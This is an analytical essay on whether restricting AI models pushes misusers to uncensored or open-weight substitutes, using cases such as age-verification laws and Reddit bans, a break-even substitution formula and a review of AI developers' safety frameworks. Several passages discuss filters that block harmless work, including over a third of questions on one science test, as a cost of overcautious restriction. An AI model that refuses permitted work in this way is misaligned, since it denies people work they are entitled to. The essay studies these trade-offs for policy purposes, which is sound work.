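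In a summary by the American Economic Association, Alpert raised the possibility that the new pill might still have a long-term benefit by keeping some people from starting. But Powell and Pacula later followed the states for longer and found that the more exposed states also had larger increases in fentanyl deaths, and that overdose deaths rose overall.

Someone who leaves a filtered chatbot for an uncensored model moves to a less controlled product, like an OxyContin user who switches to heroin. But many OxyContin users were addicted, and few people who misuse AI are addicted in the same sense. Heroin is also at least as potent as OxyContin, whereas an uncensored model is often less capable than the filtered one.

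### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults. Another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from most of these states, while XVideos, a Czech competitor, ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to measure the response to state age-verification laws. They used states that didn't yet have a law to estimate what searches would have been without one. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, searches for XVideos were 48% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 24% higher.

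The rise at XVideos offset only about a third of the fall at Pornhub, even though the first two figures are similar in size, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. Lang and colleagues caution that the two sites make up only about 40% of the market, and that searches aren't visits. Google also assigns searches to states by internet address, so it can assign a VPN user's searches to the wrong state.

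Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided that last problem by using browsing records from about 555,000 computers and mobile devices whose home states they knew. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites before the restrictions:

- 50 were on sites that never restricted access.
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs.
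- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- 10 stopped.

The restrictions could affect only the 50 hours spent on restricted sites. Of those hours, 20% moved to other sites, 60% stayed on the same sites and 20% stopped. Most of the leakage was therefore evasion rather than substitution, which is more like jailbreaking a model than switching to a rival one. This matters for policy because age checks built into phones could catch VPN users but wouldn't stop anyone from visiting a site that ignores the law.

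Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites. Their records also leave out private browsing windows and everyone under 18, the group the laws are meant to protect. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but the fall was larger on desktop computers in homes with children than on those in homes without.

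Britain has more direct evidence on children. Its age checks took effect in July 2025, and Ofcom, the regulator, tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). In a month, 8% of the children visited a pornography site, and half of those visited only sites with age checks. 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. But one 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub before the checks visited 25 sites afterward. Ofcom concludes that age checks work at individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them. Only five of the children who visited such sites took part both before and after the change, so the study is better evidence of how children search than of a trend.

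Some of the evasion may have been temporary. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports that daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the age checks to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November. VPNs also make a site's figures hard to interpret. Pornhub says its UK visitors fell by 77%, but the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* notes that some people may still be visiting through a VPN.

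Of the four cases, this one is the most like hosted chatbots, since users can reach a rival in seconds and some rivals operate under weaker rules. The main difference is that free video sites are close substitutes for one another, while AI models vary widely in what they can do. Regulators can also act against the substitutes. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 pornography services, and 73% of those services have since added age checks or blocked British users. A regulator could put similar pressure on companies that host AI models, though that would not stop people from using downloaded copies.

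### Reddit bans

In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting. Both communities set up their own websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

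Both communities shrank after they moved. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and fewer newcomers joined. The remaining members posted more per person, mostly because the people who moved had already been more active than those who did not. Users with the same name on both sites typically posted about 43% less after The_Donald's move and 31% less after the Incels move.

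Toxicity is harder to assess. The share of posts that software rated as severely toxic rose by about 32% among the matched users from The_Donald but did not change significantly among those from Incels. If the share rose by 32% across all of The_Donald's posts while their number fell by 55%, the number of severely toxic posts would still fall by about 41%. However, a small, angrier group could be more dangerous than a large one, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between posts and real-world harm is unclear.

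This study is weaker than the state comparisons because it doesn't compare these communities with similar ones that Reddit left alone. Anything else that happened around the time of a move could look like an effect of the ban. For example, the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 coincided with a surge in posts on The_Donald's new site, although the main results held when the researchers left out the period after the killing. They also followed only one new website per community, so members who went elsewhere counted as having left.

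Later work suggests that this omission could matter. When the social network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users became more active on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites didn't fall, according to a 2023 study by Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi, West and Watts.

Users give up less by moving to an uncensored AI model than by moving to a new forum, because a forum loses value when most of its members stay behind, while a model works just as well for one user as for a million. The fall in newcomers may apply better to AI restrictions. Reddit put these forums in front of people who weren't looking for them, and a popular chatbot is also readily available to someone who has a harmful idea on a whim. That person is much less likely to come across an uncensored model by accident.

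### Crime prevention in particular places

If a town installs better street lighting, burglars may move to the next street. Or they may avoid the whole neighbourhood because they don't know where the improvements end. Criminologists call the second effect diffusion of benefits.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make specific crimes harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 tests for side effects and diffusion of benefits (crime reductions beyond the intended targets) in 27%. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to estimate the overall result. In those where crime moved to other places, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

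The weighted displacement quotient, developed by Bowers and Johnson, compares the change near a project with the change inside it. It uses crime counts for the target area (A), a surrounding buffer zone (B) and a control area farther away (C):

quotient = (B after/C after − B before/C before) / (A after/C after − A before/C before)

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 200 to 210 in the buffer and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The quotient is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.06 − 0.10), or −0.25, so a quarter of the prevented burglaries appear to have moved to the buffer. A positive quotient would mean that the buffer benefited too, and a quotient below −1 would mean that displacement exceeded the reduction in the target area. These interpretations apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area.

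The result depends heavily on the control area. If burglaries there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, we would expect 90 in the target area and 180 in the buffer without the project. With the same local figures, the target would then have 30 fewer than expected and the buffer 30 more. The quotient would be −1, which would suggest that the project did not reduce burglaries overall.

A buffer also misses offenders who travel farther or switch to another kind of crime. Many evaluations cover small areas with few crimes, so failing to detect displacement is weak evidence that none occurred.

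A much larger experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither to 1,919 streets. Crime appeared to move to nearby streets, especially property crime, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. They found some evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city, and suggest that a visible state presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones.

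Distance protects some streets from a displaced burglar but doesn't separate AI models, so the buffer for AI would have to be the models closest in ability to the restricted one. If several developers counted harmful requests the same way, researchers could calculate a similar quotient, though it would miss anyone who moved to a private copy of a model. Diffusion of benefits is also possible if someone who loses an account at one company assumes that other companies are watching too.

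### Conditions for large displacement

The substitutes varied in how closely they matched what was restricted. XVideos offered much the same thing as Pornhub, and heroin has similar effects to OxyContin, but the new forums had a fraction of Reddit's audience. For AI, the match depends on the task and gets closer as open-weight models catch up.

The OxyContin case shows that even a low substitution rate can cancel the benefit of a restriction if the substitute is dangerous enough. For AI, that danger depends on how far the substitute's weaker abilities offset its lack of supervision.

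Whether risk shifts depends partly on the strength of demand, because people driven by addiction or profit keep looking for another route. AI-enabled fraud is probably closer to Bogotá's property crime, while harassment in a moment of anger is closer to the crimes of passion that may have fallen there.

Much of the effort of switching to an unrestricted alternative comes only once. Someone who installs a VPN to get past one blocked site can use it for the next, and someone who sets up an uncensored model after a refusal has it ready for every later request. A developer that blocks many harmless requests may therefore give people a reason to install a tool that will also answer dangerous ones.

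## Calculating net risk from substitution rates and counterfactuals

As the OxyContin case showed, the net effect of a restriction depends both on how many people switch and on how much harm they do afterwards. A short formula combines the two.

### The break-even substitution rate

Suppose a developer blocks N uses of a model, each of which would have caused h0 units of harm on average. A share s of these uses goes ahead by another route and causes h1 units each. The rest don't happen. The restriction removes N × h0 units of harm and adds N × s × h1, so:

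change in harm = N × (s × h1 − h0)

A negative result means that total harm falls. The result is zero when s = h0/h1, which is the break-even substitution rate.

In a hypothetical case, a restriction blocks 1,000 uses that would each cause 2 units of harm on the restricted model and 5 on the substitute. The break-even substitution rate is 2/5, or 40%.

- If 22% of the uses move, they cause 1,100 units of harm instead of the original 2,000, so harm falls by 900.
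- If 70% move, they cause 3,500 units, so harm rises by 1,500.

The 22% matches the Swiss estimate for men who lost access to army guns, but there is no reason to expect the same rate for AI.

The number of blocked uses affects the size of the change in harm but not its direction. If the substitute causes 1 unit of harm per use, the break-even rate is 200%, so harm falls even if everyone switches. If the available substitutes are much worse at a task, such as a long cyberattack, a developer may therefore not need to know the substitution rate.

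h1 is easy to get wrong because it averages over only the uses that move, not over everyone the restriction blocked. In the earlier example of 80 opportunistic misusers and 20 professional criminals, the substitute was no more dangerous than the original for any given user. But h0 would be 2.8 and h1 about 5.8, because criminals made up more than half of those who switched.

The formula also assumes that each blocked use leads to at most one use elsewhere. Someone who installs an uncensored model after a refusal may keep using it. If each of the 220 uses that moved in the first case led to two uses of the substitute, harm would rise by 200 units instead of falling by 900.

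### Adding defenders and splitting the groups

Defenders fit the same formula with negative numbers, because their uses prevent harm. The values in this table are again invented.

| Group | Blocked uses | Substitution rate | h0 | h1 | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misusers | 900 | 10% | 1 | 1 | −810 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 100 | 90% | 11 | 8 | −380 |
| Defenders | 2,000 | 70% | −1 | −1 | +600 |
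| Total | 3,000 | | | | −590 |

Here the adversaries' substitute is a bit worse than the restricted model, and the restriction reduces harm overall. Now suppose the substitute keeps no records, so nobody catches the adversaries early and they cause 25 units of harm per use. Their row changes to +1,150 and the total to +940. Although the adversaries account for only 3% of the blocked uses, the total becomes positive once their h1 exceeds about 15.

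The defenders' substitution rate can also change the sign of the total. If only 30% of their blocked uses go ahead by another route, their row rises to +1,400 and the total rises to +210, even if the attackers' behavior stays the same.

The full calculation needs three more terms:

- **Lost benefits.** The filters also block harmless work. If this costs the equivalent of 100 units, the total goes from −590 to −490.
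- **Delay.** Misuse that happens later does less harm if people have used the time to prepare. The misusers who switch cause 810 units of harm in the table. If software patches prevent a tenth of that, the total falls to −571.
- **Rare catastrophes.** If the restriction lowers the chance of a loss of 1 million units by one in 10,000, the expected saving is 100 units and the total is −671.

The last term can be far larger than the others. If the catastrophe would cause 100 million units of harm, the same small change in probability amounts to 10,000 units. The term can also have the opposite sign, for instance if withholding a model leads to riskier use inside the company. A developer should therefore publish the total with and without this term, so that readers can see whether the decision depends on it.

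### Measured inputs and guesses

Nobody has measured all the inputs for any AI restriction. For some of them, there is at least related evidence.

| Input | Closest evidence for AI | What is still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked uses | Developers' logs; the filters on Fable 5 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch | How many of the blocked uses were malicious |
| Substitution rate | Interviews and case reports | The rate for any group of misusers |
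| Harm per use | Benchmarks of what each model can do | How much harm people do with those abilities |
| Lost defensive use | Accounts from teams such as Hugging Face's | How often defenders give up, and which attacks they would have stopped |
| Lost benefits | A science test on which filters blocked over a third of the questions | What the lost answers were worth |
| Delay | A gap of about four to seven months between closed and open-weight models in hacking | How soon a given attacker can use the open model, and what defenders do in the meantime |
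| Catastrophic loss | Nothing comparable | Both the probability and the size |

Rough ranges can still be useful. Suppose a developer thinks that a use of the substitute causes between half and four times as much harm as a use of the restricted model. The break-even rate is then between 25% and 200%. Evidence that fewer than a quarter of misusers switch would show that the restriction reduces net risk, at least under the basic formula. If the evidence showed that half of them switch, the developer would have to find out more about the substitute to know whether the restriction helps.

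### Marginal risk in six steps

The formula calculates how a restriction changes total harm. Researchers who study open-weight models usually calculate the marginal risk of a release, which is the same number with the opposite sign. In the first example, allowing the use would add 2 units of harm but avoid the 1.1 units that substitution would have caused, so its marginal risk is 0.9.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk:

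1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters, for example, catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
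6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its risk assessment steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete. The six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but none of them shows on its own that open models increased the risk to society. Researchers also disagreed about open models partly because they had covered different steps.

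Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open model to a particular victim and run it on a phone.

The first judgement rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can now write working exploits. Assessments of marginal risk therefore need repeating with each generation of models.

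The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with a closed model instead of a world without the model, but they warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, because its safeguards may fail. They also acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of not releasing and any risk that nobody has thought of yet. The formula above can include the first two only if someone can estimate them.

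### Objections to marginal risk

One complaint is that the baseline rises with every release. Once one company publishes a model that can write working exploits, the next such model seems to add almost no risk, even if the world was much safer two years earlier.

A developer can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does so for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. But a fixed baseline overstates how much a single restriction can reduce risk. If everyone has 2026 tools, blocking a model that is only slightly better won't return risk to its 2021 level. A moving baseline is therefore right for estimating the effect of one restriction, while a fixed baseline is right for judging whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk.

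Small increases in risk also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each release may raise risk by up to 5%, ten releases can raise it by 63% without anyone breaking the rule. The obvious remedy is to cap the total increase since a fixed date, but someone would have to decide which company gets to use the allowance.

Using marginal risk also lets each developer cite the others' releases to justify its own. Suppose a capability does no harm if two companies both withhold it, 10 units of harm if one releases it, and 11 if both do. Once both have released it, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent only 1 unit. Their marginal risks add up to 2 units, which leaves the other 9 attributed to neither company.

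In this example the first company to release can't claim that it added little, because its release added 10 units. The problem arises when a company counts a rival's release that it only expects. If each company thinks the other will publish next month, each may see its own release as bringing the harm forward by only a few weeks, and both publish. A rule that counts only what rivals have actually released would block this reasoning, but it wouldn't help after the first release, when the second company really does add little. At that point it is useful to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, which decision the whole field should adopt.

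### How safety frameworks treat rivals' releases

OpenAI's framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is mostly about the catastrophic term in the calculation. It has a clause on rivals. If another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then:

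- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The conditions rule out lowering safeguards in secret or because of a rumour. However, the third condition offers little protection when the rival has released open weights. For example, Kimi K3's safeguards against hacking were so weak that almost any working filter would be more protective. The first condition is also easier to meet after a rival's release has raised the baseline.

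OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account in a less visible way. When its internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this step.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting these rules. On 1 September the company was still using the existing framework, under which it classed Astra as its first model with critical hacking capabilities (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training practices as still in progress. OpenAI could use the rewrite to tighten the third condition, for example by setting a minimum level of protection that applies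 whatever rivals do.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and risk reports. Anthropic introduced this structure in February. In its review, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports but worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

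That preference also makes sense for the calculation. If a company promises to withhold a capability regardless of what its rivals do, then drops the promise under pressure, everyone who planned around it will have used the wrong substitution rate. But a clause that lets a company loosen its restrictions when its rivals do makes substitution easier, because people who leave one service will find the next one less strict than it used to be.

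### Coordinated restriction

If several developers adopt the same restriction, blocked users have fewer alternatives, so the substitution rate should fall for each developer, though this doesn't guarantee less harm.

In the earlier example, the 1,000 blocked uses would each have caused 2 units of harm. Suppose 400 of them move to a rival's hosted model, where they also cause 2 units each, and 150 move to an uncensored model, where they cause 5 each. The substitution rate is 55%, and the restriction prevents 450 of the original 2,000 units of harm.

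If the rival adopts the same rule, and half of the 400 uses stop while half move to the uncensored model, the substitution rate falls to 35%. But the 350 remaining uses cause 1,750 units, so the two companies together prevent only 250 units among these users. If only a quarter of the 400 move to the uncensored model and the rest stop, the companies prevent 750. For the users who had gone to the rival, coordination is a second restriction with the same break-even rate, so it reduces risk only if fewer than 40% of their uses move to the uncensored model.

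Coordination therefore works best when it also covers the least supervised route. Developers could agree not to release the weights of models above some level of ability, and companies that host other people's models could apply common rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require both hosting services and developers to secure the systems they control. These measures would not affect copies people have already downloaded. A common rule may also strengthen the leading proprietary models, as Kireyev and Vitorino found for content moderation.

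The main current proposal would limit development instead of access. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival companies to agree on limits they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If every company kept to such a limit, blocked users would have no stronger model to switch to. The limit would also cover models that companies keep for internal use, which a limit on release doesn't.

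Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, its models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but hasn't said where the first limit should be.

The scores aren't directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.8 and 0.6 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided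 that every company used the same test passages and kept them out of training. Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements.

A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair for now, since companies can't be held to a limit with no number. But they could hardly agree on a number before agreeing on what to measure.

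Getting everyone to agree is the harder part. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development together. Safeguards also add costs that a rival can avoid by skipping them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

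An agreement that covered only American companies would leave out the Chinese developers whose open-weight models have been the best substitutes so far. If those developers kept improving at their recent pace, they would reach the agreement's capability limit within months. The agreement would then delay misuse without preventing much of it.

### A measurement plan

Developers could replace many of the guesses with data. Before introducing a restriction, a developer should write down the substitution rate and harm ratio it expects for each group of users, so that later evidence can prove those estimates wrong. Commey proposes something similar for release reviews, which would estimate how long each group needs to find a substitute. Four kinds of study would then help.

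A developer could stagger a new filter, introducing it for a random half of its business customers in March and for the rest in May. Until May, the second group shows what the first would have done without the filter. This resembles comparing states that passed age-verification laws at different times. Randomising whole organisations is better than randomising individual accounts, because colleagues share accounts and workarounds. The method suits borderline requests, such as ordinary security work, but a developer shouldn't leave a known route to mass harm open for two months to get a cleaner comparison.

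**Follow-up surveys.** The developer could ask blocked users what they did next, once after a week and again after three months to catch those who had been waiting. If about 30% switched to a substitute, roughly 320 random replies are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. People who intended harm won't readily admit to switching, but researchers can give them some deniability by having each person secretly flip a coin, answer "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. If 65% say yes, about 30% really switched, and nobody can tell which of them did. The coin adds noise, so the survey would need about 1,400 replies for the same precision. Most criminals will probably still ignore the survey, so this method should work better for defenders and ordinary users.

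When one AI company blocks a malicious request, another may receive a nearly identical one soon after. A neutral organisation could compare coded fingerprints of malicious requests across companies and report only the number of matches. Some requests would match by chance, so the organisation should also count matches from before the restriction took effect and look for an increase. If hosts of open-weight models took part, the count would give a minimum substitution rate among people who actually misuse AI, which surveys cannot provide. It would still miss anyone running a private copy of a model.

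**Incident tracing.** The other three methods measure where people go, but calculating net risk also requires measuring the harm they do there. Investigators of fraud, hacking and abuse could record which model the offender used, whether a different model had refused first, and how much damage followed. Casper and colleagues see the lack of better tools for tracing models as an important gap in research on open weights, because scattered usage is hard for researchers to follow. Tracing is difficult even for a skilled victim such as Hugging Face, and someone running a private copy has no reason to come forward as OpenAI did. Seized computers may provide better records, but mostly of careless offenders, because they are easier to catch.
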